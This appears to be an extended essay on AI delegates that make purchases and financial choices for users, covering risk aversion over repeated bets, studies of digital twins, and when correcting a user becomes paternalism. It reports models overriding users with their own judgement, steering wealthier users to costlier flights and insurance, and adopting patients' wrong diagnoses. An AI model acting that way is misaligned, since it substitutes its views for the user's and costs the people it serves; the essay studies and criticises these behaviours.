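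Turning down the hundred bets is hard to defend. Thoma (2019) shows in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* that, for the theory to account for someone who always refuses the single bet, an extra dollar would have to matter at most 0.2% as much to him when he was $2,000 richer as when he was $100 poorer. Hardly anyone values money that way.

Stefánsson thinks Samuelson's colleague can rationally refuse one bet and accept 100. Samuelson's proof assumes that if the colleague would refuse one more bet whatever the result of the first 99, he should also refuse it before knowing that result. But the extra bet wins half the time, which is a reason to want it as part of a large package. People who think the choices in Allais's problem can be rational already have reason to reject this assumption.

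If Stefánsson is right, the colleague isn't making a mistake, but his delegate still has to choose which of his answers to copy. It will refuse every bet if it copies his answer to a single bet, and accept every bet if it copies his answer to the hundred.

### Acting for one person or across all cases

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) argues that the right policy depends on whom an artificial agent acts for, which is often unclear. She calls this the moral proxy problem. The agent might act for an individual, such as its user, who would otherwise have faced the choice alone, or for a designer or regulator, who decides how thousands of such agents will behave.

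Thoma's main example is an automated rescue centre that can send a team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people, and otherwise it will save nobody. Going to the second would save 1.5 people on average, but many people would choose the first, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that.

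Suppose a designer has to settle a hundred such cases at once. The safe policy of always choosing the first accident saves 100 people, while the risky policy of always choosing the second saves 150 on average. Compared with the safe choice, each rescue attempt at the second accident either gains two lives or loses one, so this is Samuelson's bet with lives in place of hundreds of dollars. The chance that the risky policy saves fewer people is again about 0.04%. Thoma thinks it would be unreasonable for the designer to choose the safe policy.

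A system that acts for individuals should sometimes be cautious, while a system that considers all cases together should be neutral towards risk. If designers copy people's considered judgements about single cases, the overall result will almost certainly be worse. If they make the system neutral, it will make choices that the people involved could reasonably have refused, and governments or technology companies will control decisions that individuals used to make. Thoma writes in a shorter version of the argument that "we can't do both," and she doesn't think either answer is right in every context.

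For a personal delegate, it matters a great deal who gains and who loses. Suppose a company has 100,000 users, each buying one appliance. If their delegates all decline the 20-euro warranty, the users save about a million euros in total, even after paying for repairs. But about 5,000 of them will face a 200-euro repair bill, and the others won't share their savings with them. The average saving doesn't protect a cautious user from that bill. If her delegate works for her, the total across all users doesn't justify taking a risk that she would refuse.

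### When all the bets belong to one user

If the same user takes all hundred bets, she receives both the winnings and the losses, so the view across all cases is a view of her own finances. Thoma allows for this in a footnote, which says that people who face a particular risk very often may have reason to be neutral about it even when they consider only themselves.

Thoma's 2019 paper develops the point using Buchak's theory. A person who squares probabilities, like the cautious patient in the earlier example, also values one of Samuelson's bets at −25, though for a different reason. She refuses two bets together but accepts three or more. Thoma argues that because everyone faces a long series of small risks, a person who plans for the whole series and keeps to her plan should treat each one almost neutrally, even if she is cautious by temperament.

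It is hard to keep to the plan when the bets come one at a time. In *The Tragedy of the Risk Averse*, Stefánsson (2020) imagines a person as a series of selves, each able to decide only about its own day's bet. A single bet isn't worth taking, and accepting today doesn't make tomorrow's self accept. Each self therefore refuses while hoping that the later ones will accept, and the person takes no bets although she wanted all hundred. Stefánsson compares this to people overusing a common pasture, where everyone would benefit from a rule that nobody has reason to follow alone.

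A delegate can apply that rule for its user. Thoma calculates that someone who squares probabilities and foresees that he would refuse the bets would pay over $4,000 to bind himself to a hundred of Samuelson's bets. A user can get much the same result by telling her delegate to accept every bet of this kind up to a certain size.

The number of bets the user needs depends on the odds. If she buys thirty appliances over the years and insures them all, she pays 600 euros to avoid repairs that would cost 300 on average. If she insures none, she ends up worse off only if at least four break, and the chance of that is about 6%. With a hundred appliances, the chance of ending up worse off falls to about 1%. Declining warranties therefore looks good over a lifetime, but it is far less safe than a hundred of Samuelson's bets.

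Long shots average out even more slowly. Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* compares a donation that will certainly cure one person of blindness with another that has a 1% chance of curing 101. The second cures slightly more people on average. But for a donor with a standard cautious utility function (the logarithm of one plus the number cured), it becomes the better policy only if the choice comes up at least 5,060 times. For some other utility functions, no number of repetitions is enough.

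### Showing people the whole distribution

Samuelson's colleague could see that a hundred bets were a good offer, but others may need help to see it. Benartzi and Thaler (1999), in *Risk Aversion or Myopia?*, offered people repeated plays of a gamble. Many who declined accepted once they saw the distribution of total results. People also reacted to how much they could lose on a single play, even when the overall distribution stayed the same. Benartzi and Thaler call this myopic loss aversion, because people look at each play separately.

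These refusals look more like factual errors than preferences, because people changed their minds when they saw the odds for the whole series. A delegate could tell its user that a hundred bets have a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money, then ask whether she wants them. If she still says no, her refusal deserves more respect than one based on a vague impression that a hundred bets are a hundred times as dangerous as one bet.

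Benartzi and Thaler found something similar with retirement savings. Workers put more of their money into stocks when they saw long-term returns than when they saw one-year returns. It is less clear here that the delegate should show only the long-term figures, because they suit a worker who won't touch the money for thirty years, but someone who may need it next spring has good reason to look at one-year returns. The delegate should choose which period to show based on when the user will need the money, not on which figures would lead the user to buy more stocks.

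### Losses that don't average out

Even a very favourable series of bets can go badly at the start. Suppose the user takes Samuelson's bets in euros, one at a time, and has 250 euros left after setting aside next month's rent. Although she has only a 0.04% chance of being behind after a hundred bets, she has about a 24% chance of being at least 300 euros down at some point, usually within the first dozen. If the rent is due then, she can't pay it in full unless someone lends her the money, even if she could expect to win it back later.

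If she misses a rent payment, she can also lose much more than the amount she is short. She may have to pay a fee or lose her flat, and she may have to stop betting before later wins could make up for her losses. A delegate should therefore set aside enough money for her bills and take small bets only with the rest. A person who weighted gains and losses equally would want this limit too, so it doesn't depend on loss aversion.

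Averaging also requires the risks to be largely independent. Thoma and Stefánsson both make this assumption, and it is reasonable for coin tosses. But if the user buys several appliances from the same faulty production line, they may all break. A delegate can create the same problem by repeating a mistake. If it misreads the terms of a cheap travel insurance policy, every trip will have the same gap in cover. A person who chose afresh each time might make more mistakes, but would be less likely to repeat the same one.

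Investments raise another difficulty, because a loss reduces the money available to grow later. *The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner, 2026) studies an expected-utility maximiser who controls a randomly growing quantity, such as wealth, over a long period. It finds that the best decisions generally depend on extremely unlikely outcomes, including ruin. So a delegate still has to consider its user's attitude to very unlikely disasters, even if her pension has decades to grow.

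Some decisions are also too large or too rare for averaging to help. Wilkinson shows that cautious theories can still differ from simple averaging when a person has few decisions left to make, or when the stakes are high enough, even if she faces thousands of smaller risks afterwards. A delegate could reasonably be risk-neutral about a user's warranties while copying her caution about selling her house, and become more cautious with her pension as she gets older.

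### Carrying out a decision later

Delegation also puts time between the user's decision and the action. If she gives a standing instruction to save, the delegate moves the money on payday without any temptation to spend it, because software gets no enjoyment from spending.

The user's temptation again affects the delegate's choices if the developer trains the delegate to do what the user would do at that moment, or if the delegate gives her past choices more weight than her instructions, as GPT-5.4 often did in Ellis and Huang's experiment.

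The same separation can help with small risks. Once the user has decided to decline warranties on cheap appliances, she doesn't have to hear a salesman describe a flooded kitchen each time she buys one. But she also won't hear him mention that a particular washing machine often breaks down, so the delegate has to look for that information itself.

### When the user doesn't see the result

A person who makes her own choices can learn from the results. After buying a dozen warranties and making one small claim, she might decide that warranties aren't worth the money. If a delegate buys them for her, she may never notice how much they cost or how rarely she uses them. The delegate keeps copying the preference she had before she handed over the task. Because it now makes these choices itself, it also gets no new ones from her that could show she has changed her mind.

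This is a problem even for someone who thinks a delegate should reproduce its user's mistakes. If the user had been buying the warranties herself, she might have learned to say no by the tenth. In that case, a delegate that keeps saying yes is copying a choice she would no longer make.

The obvious remedy is to show her the results, but showing them too often could make her too cautious. *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking* (Thaler, Tversky and colleagues, 1997) reports an experiment in which the investors who received the most frequent feedback took the least risk and earned the least money. The experiment didn't involve delegates, but it suggests that a message after every loss could frighten a loss-averse user out of a policy that serves her well.

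A yearly statement seems a better way to report small purchases. It could show the user that twelve warranties cost 240 euros and paid for one repair of 200 euros. For rare risks, it should also give the odds, because a year without a fire is almost no evidence about whether she needs home insurance.

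## What delegates built on language models do with their users' biases

A delegate has to predict its user's mistakes before it can copy or correct them. In experiments, the language models used to build delegates often fail to predict these mistakes. They tend to choose more rationally than the person they are imitating, and they introduce tendencies of their own.

### A good score without the mistakes

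In the lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang, the delegate given past choices beat the delegate given written instructions by three points. Its lead was widest for people whose choices showed Allais's inconsistency, and the two delegates did not clearly differ for the quarter of participants who never showed it. This pattern suggests, but does not establish, that the delegate given past choices had learned to copy the inconsistencies.

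It is doubtful that past choices mainly conveyed the inconsistencies, because the delegate's lead was about the same on every kind of question. It matched 99% of choices against 95% on easy questions, 70% against 66% on questions designed to bring out Allais's inconsistency, and 69% against 66% on hard questions. If past choices had mainly conveyed the inconsistencies, the lead should have been larger on the questions that test for them.

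Ellis and Huang also fitted an expected-utility model to each person's 13 past choices. Such a model can't predict an Allais reversal, so it gets at least one of the two choices wrong whenever someone makes one. It still matched 75% of the new choices, which is statistically indistinguishable from Claude's 74%, and it agreed with Claude's predictions 80% of the time. A model based on prospect theory, which does allow for the reversal, performed similarly. So a delegate can be this accurate while treating all users as consistent choosers, and its match rate doesn't show whether it has learned their biases.

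A delegate given a person's answers to only two of the hard questions, or two of the Allais questions, did about as well as the delegate with written instructions. That helps a company that wants to set up a delegate quickly, but two answers can hardly show whether a user has a stable bias or was careless once.

Users who write poor instructions could ask a model to write them instead. When Claude wrote a description of each person from the 13 choices, a delegate given the description matched 73% of new choices, about as many as the delegate given the choices themselves. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, and the ones people wrote averaged 239. The words "expected" and "value" were seven times as common in Claude's descriptions, and "highest" and "chance" were five times as common in people's. Claude's description may make a user sound more calculating than she is, so she should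 read it before approving it.

Even if a delegate has always agreed with its user, it may not share the user's preferences. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) proves in a theoretical model that all of an AI's recommendations can fit a person's preferences even though the AI ranks some options differently. As with the theorems on inferring goals from behaviour, the same choices can have more than one explanation.

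### Twins that reason better than their originals

Lottery choices cover only a small part of what a delegate might do. Researchers have tested a wider range of behaviour with "digital twins", language models given detailed information about a real person and asked to answer questions as that person would. Many of these tests use Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which more than 2,000 Americans each answered over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and circumstances.

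Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited these people back for 19 new studies and gave the same questions to their twins. For each of 164 outcomes, they calculated accuracy as 1 minus the distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748. The same model averaged 0.746 when given only the person's demographic details and 0.734 when given no information about the person. Random answers averaged 0.629.

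The detailed information helped more with telling people apart. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was still weak, at about 0.20, compared with 0.145 for the demographic version. Twins also varied less than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, but GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models did no better when Peng and colleagues tried them. The personal data may be part of the problem, since a conventional statistical model that had the same data, and had also seen up to 650 other people's answers to the question it was predicting, stayed below a correlation of 0.29.

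A delegate that varies too little between users gives them much the same biases. Suppose one user is strongly loss-averse and another is barely loss-averse. A delegate that shifts its choices for both towards the model's usual answer may buy too few warranties for the first and too many for the second, even if it is right about users on average.

The twins' usual answer also tends to be too rational. The information about each person included results from 16 experiments on biases, yet in the new studies the twins' answers showed knowledge their humans lacked and better quantitative judgement. They also didn't show two common effects of the available options on choice. In the attraction effect, adding an option that is clearly worse than another makes that other option more popular. In the compromise effect, people lean towards the middle option.

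Liu and colleagues reported a similar tendency in 2024 in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*. Peng and colleagues found an exception. Twins showed no default effect in a newly designed experiment, but a strong one in a classic experiment that researchers have discussed for twenty years. The published result was probably in the model's training data. If so, a twin may show a famous bias because people in general are known to have it, whether or not its own user does.

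To study particular biases, Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, built twins from the same dataset with six models and checked whether they reproduced 16 effects that the human participants had shown. Gemma-4-31B reproduced five, and the best model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, reproduced eleven.

When the models failed to reproduce human biases, they mostly reasoned better than people do. People who have already spent money on a project tend to spend more to finish it, but five of the six models showed the opposite tendency. None of the three DeepSeek models changed its attitude to risk when the same outcomes appeared as losses instead of gains. When people estimate how many countries Africa has, their answers usually shift towards a number they have just seen. Qwen 2.5 Max ignored that number and gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases.

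Another example is omission bias, the tendency to prefer a harm caused by inaction over a smaller harm caused by action. In a scenario about a vaccine, roughly 45% of people typically refuse it, compared with between 0.2% and 9.4% of the twins for which Zhang and Ma give figures. In a guessing task where the best strategy is to always bet on the more likely outcome, 30% of the people and every model did so.

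These effects are mostly comparisons between groups, so reproducing eleven of them doesn't show that DeepSeek V4-Flash gave the right bias to the right person. Zhang and Ma found that correlations for individual answers were mostly below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than chance. Their best result came from one of the newer models they compared, so later models may do better at the group effects.

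### Why accidental improvement is a problem

A delegate that is too rational might seem to correct its user's biases without being designed to. It could decline the warranty and buy the generic painkiller simply because it doesn't expect its user to choose badly.

But such a delegate never predicts what its user would choose, so it isn't judging her choice to be a mistake, and it can't tell her when it has departed from that choice. A user who likes being careful could set her delegate to copy her on insurance and still end up uninsured, with no message explaining why. The reports and "ask me" settings that would let her control her biases depend on the delegate noticing them.

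The problem is worse with the health plan. A twin that doesn't react to framing will choose the same plan whether the insurer quotes monthly or yearly prices. Her own choices don't favour either plan, so the twin's answer has to come from somewhere else, probably from the model's standard for a sensible choice. She could mistake that choice for her own preference because the twin is supposed to imitate her.

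False beliefs are a partial exception, because a model can adopt them from its user. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) tested models with simulated patients who had settled on a wrong diagnosis. The patients described their real symptoms but stressed whatever fitted that diagnosis. On 1,273 cases from a medical exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 64% with neutral patients to 25% with biased ones, the same as random guessing among four answers. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82% to 74%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73% to 66%.

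All of these models are old, so we can't use the figures to predict how a current delegate would behave. The drop in accuracy is better evidence than the share of wrong answers that agreed with the patient. That share was more than a third, but a third would agree by chance because there were three wrong answers to choose from.

Telling the models to watch for bias helped little. Having a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, make the diagnosis from the finished conversation raised accuracy by about 10 to 39 points for most of the models, though some of that gain may only reflect o1-mini being better at diagnosis. A delegate buying painkillers could still use the same arrangement, with one model discussing the purchase with the user and another checking what the packets contain.

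### Guesses based on people like the user

When a model lacks information about someone's preferences, it can fall back on what it associates with similar people. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins given full information about a person answered more like twins given only that person's demographic details than like the person.

In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested how this could harm a user. They created 32 fictional people who differed in wealth, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Personal agents built on 13 models could look up this information or read the person's emails before recommending flights, health insurance or doctoral programmes. Each agent chose five options from a fixed list of 200. Everyone made the same kind of request, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", so any systematic difference in the recommendations came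 from what the agent had learned about the person.

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier people in every category with reliable data. The differences were largest for Claude Opus 4.8, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance. For GPT-5.5, they were $92 and $122. Compared with recommendations made without personal information, flights were on average $85 more expensive for wealthy people and $51 cheaper for poorer people. Insurance was $172 a month more expensive for wealthy people and $14 cheaper for everyone else.

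Priyanshu and colleagues accept that a wealthy traveller may want a better seat. Insurance is harder to explain this way. The agents steered wealthier people towards plans with lower deductibles, which is the part of a medical bill that the patient pays before the insurer does. But a wealthy person can pay a large bill more easily, so by the usual economic reasoning she has less need for that protection. The agents seem to have followed the association between having money and spending it. (Wealthier people may still value other features of an expensive plan, such as a wider choice of doctors.)

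Explicit instructions only partly removed the pattern. When people asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to the wealthy and $128 to the poor, although the list included one at $91. Five recommendations can't all be the cheapest flight, but that doesn't explain why they differed with the user's wealth. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so a clear request removed most of the effect for these models. A numerical price limit brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A user who wants cheap insurance would therefore do better to give her delegate a price limit.

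Hiding information from the agents is less reliable. Hiding financial details removed most of the difference, but hiding employment details left it in place, and for Claude Opus 4.8 the insurance gap grew from $284 to $317 a month. Agents could also infer wealth from emails unrelated to the request. Claude Opus 4.8's gap for flights was $248 when it had two emails and $59 when it had the full inbox. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that agents open the financial emails first, and that the rest of the inbox then weakens the impression those emails give. More information about a user can therefore make a delegate's guess less crude, if it concerns more than her money.

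The study used invented people, a single request each time and only two levels of wealth, which may exaggerate the differences. It also tested recommendations rather than purchases. If a delegate with the same tendency bought the first flight on its list, the user would pay for it without seeing the cheaper ones.

Sellers can influence a delegate too. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) uses consumer-choice experiments to study how agents choose, and builds on *LLM Agents are Hypersensitive to Nudges* by Cherep, Maes and Singh. An agent may therefore avoid a bias in a psychologist's questionnaire but still react to a shop's layout, so the health plan's prices should be in the same units before the model sees them.

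Some departures from what a user wants are simply mistakes. Gupta (2026), in *The Delegation Blind Spot*, gave two small models numerical weights for everything an imaginary customer cared about, so that they didn't have to infer any preferences. GPT-5.4 Mini picked the best of four options in 73% of tasks and GPT-5.4 Nano in 56%. Larger models would probably do better, but a delegate that surprises its user may have miscalculated rather than recognized one of her biases.

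### Asking a model what is good for someone

A developer can also tell a model to serve its user's interests instead of imitating her. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared these two instructions using votes on public policy. Its terms come from an old debate about elected representatives. A delegate votes as the voters would, while a trustee uses their own judgement. Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that he would use his own judgement. In the paper's sense, a "delegate" always reproduces its user's choices.

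GPT-4o invented a hundred American voters, with a short biography for each. In the delegate condition, a model predicted how each voter would vote on a proposal. In the trustee condition, it estimated how good voting yes and voting no would be for that voter, on a scale from 0 to 100, in each of six five-year periods. Fulay and colleagues then added up the scores for each vote:

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅.

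Here u₀ is the score for the first five years, u₁ is the score for the next five, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Suppose a yes vote scores 40 in the first period and 60 in each later one, while a no vote scores 60 in the first and 50 in each later one. With α at 1, yes wins by 340 to 310. With α at 0.3, no wins by about 81 to 66. In another version, the model gave each vote one short-term and one long-term score, and Fulay and colleagues varied their weights.

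The formula applies the same discount to every period of waiting, like δ in the savings example, and the experimenters set that discount. A trustee with a high α therefore replaces the voter's patience with the level the experimenters chose, rather than removing present bias from the voter's choice.

Fulay and colleagues tested five questions on which experts broadly agree, such as the safety of genetically modified food, and a larger set of contested ones, such as immigration and the minimum wage. On the five questions, giving weight to the long term usually moved votes towards the expert view. For example, support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%.

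When the model judged voters' long-term interests instead of copying them, its votes on contested questions moved towards its own default, meaning its answer when it had no voter to represent. Agreement with the default rose from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The change was largest for voters who had disagreed with the model. On contested votes, agreement with the default rose from 19% to nearly 62% for Republican profiles and fell from 92% to 86% for Democratic profiles.

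Drifting towards the experts and drifting towards the model's own opinion may be the same effect, because the models' defaults already agreed with the experts on all five expert questions. To separate the two, researchers would need questions on which a model's default is wrong. One result hints that poor scores could move a model away from the experts. GPT-4o-mini opposed higher tariffs by default, as most economists do, but after it scored the long-term effects, only 3% of its votes still opposed them. Fulay and colleagues attribute this to a weak model giving unstable answers when the wording of a proposal changed.

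Voting is also a strange test of what is good for one person, because a single vote almost never changes a policy and many people vote for what they think is fair to others. A model that scores a pension law by its effect on one voter's income may miss her reason for supporting it. Her own pension is different, since she gets the money and nobody else has a claim to decide how much she saves. The experiment therefore can't show how often a trustee would improve someone's private choices. And because GPT-4o generated the voters, no real person could say whether the trustee had served them well or the delegate had copied them correctly.

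It does show how easily a model's opinion can enter a judgement about someone else's interests. The same could happen with the health plan, where no fact settles whether wider cover is worth 360 euros a year. If the delegate scores each plan's long-term benefits, the scores may look like a calculation about the user but mostly reflect how much the model favours insurance. The user could more easily trust the delegate on the painkiller, because she can check the ingredient herself. A developer could test for the model's own preference by asking which plan it would recommend without a particular user in mind, then counting how often its recommendations for actual users move towards that answer.

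### What the developers ask of their models

Developers have published rules that bear on this, though they wrote them largely for conversations. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview and to care about their long-term well-being. It doesn't want Claude to serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests, and it accepts reliance on Claude that people would endorse on reflection.

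In 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI says the assistant should briefly and respectfully tell the user if it thinks a conversation is going against her broader, long-term goals. Once she understands the concern, the assistant should respect her decision.

On payday, OpenAI's procedure would have the delegate remind its user of her savings plan, then let her spend the money if she insists. This leaves the decision to her, but she already knows about the plan, so the reminder may change nothing. Under Anthropic's principles, the delegate has reason to let her spend, because the decision is hers, and reason to favor saving, which is better for her in the long term and probably what she would endorse on reflection. Neither company's rule clearly covers an instruction she gave last month to bind herself today.

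When a person's instructions and past choices conflicted, Claude followed the instructions more often than GPT-5.4 did. Ellis and Huang suggest that this reflects Anthropic's practice of training models on written principles, but they didn't test that explanation, and the descriptions of training they cite date from 2022.

A published rule also doesn't guarantee how a model will behave. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest wealth effect of the 13 models that Priyanshu and colleagues tested, although nothing in Anthropic's principles calls for selling richer people more expensive insurance. A rule that tells a model to voice its concern and then respect the answer works only if the user is available to answer. A delegate that renews a policy while its user is asleep has to make the decision itself and explain it afterwards.

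## Where correcting a user becomes paternalism

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, an act is paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, and only because of a belief that it will do that person good. A user's silence is poor evidence that she agreed to a correction, because she may have been asleep when her delegate made it, or may never check her purchases.

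Suppose the user tells her delegate to buy a washing machine with the warranty, and the delegate leaves out the warranty because it judges that she is wasting 20 euros. This meets all three conditions. The case is less clear if she asked only for "the best option". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes doing people good at their request from doing it against their will. Her request surely covers using the delegate's knowledge of prices and breakdown rates, but probably not deciding how much she should mind a 200-euro bill, since she may never have thought of that as the delegate's decision. A sensible reading is that "the best option" lets the delegate use better information and arithmetic, while she still decides what makes an option good.

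Sunstein argues that when people would rather not make a choice, respecting that wish is the opposite of paternalism. His argument supports delegation, but a user can delegate a choice and still expect the options to be judged by the user's own standards.

It makes little difference that the user didn't notice the missing warranty. Someone who is unaware of an act hasn't refused it, but she hasn't consented to it either. Being able to go back to the shop doesn't help much. The encyclopedia describes a father who doubts one child's financial sense and leaves that child's share to another child, to spend in the first child's interests. This doesn't seem to interfere with anyone's liberty, because the first child had no claim to the money. The delegate, however, is spending the user's own money.

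Other definitions are broader. In *Taking Paternalism Out of Nudge*, Abdukadirov, King and Wille (2016) follow the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who defines paternalism as influencing someone for her own good by substituting your judgement for hers because you think yours is better. The act doesn't have to restrict her. *Internal and External Paternalism* also counts acts that are merely indifferent to a person's values as paternalistic. By these standards, a company that applies the same correction for loss aversion to every customer by default may be acting paternalistically even if it lets them turn it off, because it never asked whether they like being careful.

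If the company makes the correction to earn a commission, it isn't acting for the user's good, so paternalism is the wrong complaint. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) treats exploitation and deception as separate failures of AI systems that are supposed to help people.

### Correcting means and correcting ends

In the encyclopedia's terms, a weak paternalist interferes only with people's means of pursuing their goals, while a strong paternalist also interferes with the goals. A weak paternalist would restrain a man who jumps out of a window because he believes he will float, but not a man who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. The user's painkiller habit is a milder case of the first man's mistake. She wants relief, and the brand is an expensive way to get it, so the delegate corrects her means if it buys the generic. If it replaced her coffee with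 decaf for the sake of her health, it would be correcting her goals.

Sunstein (2013), in *The Storrs Lectures*, calls the distinction between means and ends "important but troubled". One problem is that almost any goal can be described as a means to a larger one. The warranty is a poor way to keep down the average cost of appliances but a good way to avoid large bills, which may in turn help the user sleep well. A company that describes its users' goal as "financial well-being" can have its delegate decline the warranty and claim that it corrected only the user's means. If the company describes the goal as "a good life", it can make the same claim about any correction.

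A delegate should therefore describe its user's goals about as specifically as she would. London and Heidari similarly hold that a system assists someone only if it helps her advance the plans and projects that matter to her. They also object to measuring everything a person values on a single scale. Expected cost in euros is such a scale, and it leaves out any worry the warranty spares her.

The delegate corrects only her means when it puts both health plan prices in the same units. When it then picks the basic plan, it decides how much wider cover is worth to her. Her savings are different because she wants both to save and to spend, so any correction must favour one of these ends over the other.

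### Four tests for a correction

Whether something counts as a means or an end depends on how it is described, so the delegate needs more practical tests. It can ask whether the user would accept the correction once she heard the explanation, whether the correction rests on a fact she could check, whether she knows about the correction and can reverse it, and whether whoever set the standard gains from it.

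The user's acceptance matters because consent separates help from paternalism. Some philosophers justify interference by saying that everyone would agree to it, given suitable knowledge and motives. People might accept compulsory seat belts, for example, because they know they give too little weight to the future. A delegate with one user can explain a few corrections and ask whether she agrees, instead of imagining her agreement. If she was glad to get generic ibuprofen last month, it has decent grounds for buying the generic version of her hay fever tablets. But if the delegate explains only the case for its own correction, she will agree more often than she would after hearing both sides.

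A checkable factual claim is a better basis for correcting a user than a theory of rationality, because someone can discover that the claim is wrong. If the delegate is wrong about what a food contains, the user can read the ingredients on the packet. But if it mistakenly corrects for her loss aversion, it might never find out, because no similar check could show that she was right to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Many corrections rely on both facts and theory. For example, it may be a fact that a warranty costs twice what it pays back on average, but the conclusion that she shouldn't buy it depends on the theory that the average should settle the matter. The delegate can tell her the fact without refusing to buy the warranty.

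Telling the user about a correction and letting her reverse it limits the damage when the delegate is wrong. But using that right takes attention. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, considers workers whose employer enrols them in a pension plan by default. Someone who never looked at the form regains a full choice only by making the effort to consider it. A user who receives forty notes a week about corrected purchases is in the same position. The delegate should report small corrections together and send a separate message only when a lot is at stake.

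A company may be right to correct a user even when it profits from the correction, as when an insurer tells someone she has too little cover. But when the evidence is doubtful, someone who profits from one answer shouldn't decide the question. The same applies when a company chooses not to correct a user. If it earns a commission on warranties, its delegate could copy a user's loss aversion and buy them for years, and the company could call this respect for her choices.

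The delegate should not make a correction that the user would reject after a fair explanation, however good the evidence. If she would probably accept the correction, but it rests on a theory or benefits the company, the delegate should get her explicit agreement first.

| Request and correction | Would she accept it once explained? | Fact or theory? | Can she know and reverse it? | Who else might gain? |
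|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkillers (factual error): buy the generic | Probably, if she wants only relief | Fact: same ingredient and dose | Yes, at the next purchase | A shop that sells its own generic |
| Health plan (framing effect): compare yearly prices and pick the basic plan | The comparison, yes; the plan, perhaps not | The prices are facts; the value of wider cover is not | Only until enrolment closes | An insurer that pays for referrals |
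| Warranty (loss aversion): decline it | Only if she doesn't stand by her caution | The average cost is a fact; letting it decide is a theory | Only if the shop still offers the warranty | Few gain if it declines; a company on commission gains if it doesn't |
| Savings (present bias): move the money on payday | Yes a month before, perhaps not on the day | A theory, unless she has given an instruction | She can know, but instant reversal defeats the plan | A bank that holds the savings |

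Only the painkiller case passes easily. The delegate can compare the prices of the health plans on its own authority, but it should leave the choice between them to her.

### The warranty and the savings

Experienced traders may be a weaker benchmark for loss aversion than pharmacists are for painkillers. Koralus cites research by the economist John List which found that trading experience reduces the endowment effect, the gap between buying and selling prices seen in the mug experiment. This may show that loss aversion is a mistake that people correct with practice. But traders expect to part with their goods, so they may mind it less. A user who owns one washing machine and needs it every week has no reason to feel the same way.

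The delegate can still tell her what insuring thirty appliances would cost and what it would pay back on average. If she wants the warranties anyway, the only remaining objection to her choice is the theory, and a delegate that declined them would be paternalistic. If she asked for "the best option" and the delegate can't reach her before the offer expires, buying the warranty seems safer. She would lose 10 euros on average, whereas leaving her uninsured would expose her to a risk she usually pays to avoid.

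Savings are difficult because the user consents at one time and objects at another. If she has told the delegate to move 100 euros into savings every payday, doing so isn't paternalism, because the delegate is following her instruction rather than a judgment that saving is good for her. A delegate that started saving for her without an instruction, on the grounds that many older people regret having saved too little, would be paternalistic even if she later thanked it.

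Now suppose she gave the instruction but on payday tells the delegate to stop. If the delegate refuses, it acts with her earlier consent but against her present wishes. Whether that consent is enough depends on what she knew when she gave it. She agreed to this refusal if she wrote that the instruction should hold even if she objected, and set an end date, but not if she only said she would like to save more.

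Some people would justify the refusal even without such an agreement, arguing that restricting someone now can protect her autonomy later. The encyclopedia traces this argument to Mill, who used it against letting people sell themselves into slavery. But spending 100 euros on payday leaves nearly all of the user's later choices open. The argument would be stronger if she were about to take out a loan she could never repay.

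### What people do when they choose for others

Companies that set a delegate's corrections will often believe they are helping, but experiments suggest that this belief is a poor guide to whether they are. *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2021) studied people who could restrict someone else's choices. The 303 participants in this role, called choice architects, saw menus of three payment plans for a stranger and decided which plans to make available. One menu offered 15 euros in six months; 3 euros today and 10 in six months; or 5 euros today and 1 in six months. The architects had nothing to gain from the result, and they could send advice instead of removing a plan.

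The architects removed the least patient plan 33% of the time and the most patient one 5% of the time. About 38% of them never removed anything. In 65% of the cases where architects restricted the choice, they said this made the stranger better off, and in about a quarter they said it made the stranger worse off.

These architects seem to have disapproved of impatience in general, rather than just trying to protect people from present bias. To test whether present bias was the reason, Ambuehl and colleagues delayed every payment by a week, so that nothing was immediately available. The architects expected people to choose more patiently as a result, yet restricted the menus just as much or slightly more. A developer who says that a delegate corrects present bias could similarly check whether it also overrules impatient choices between two distant dates.

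The architects also went by their own preferences. Those who chose more patiently for themselves imposed more patience on others. Ambuehl and colleagues would expect the opposite if architects were trying to save others from lapses they make themselves. The architects also overestimated how many people would choose as they did. As a result, patient architects expected their stricter limits to restrict people no more often than impatient architects expected their looser limits to.

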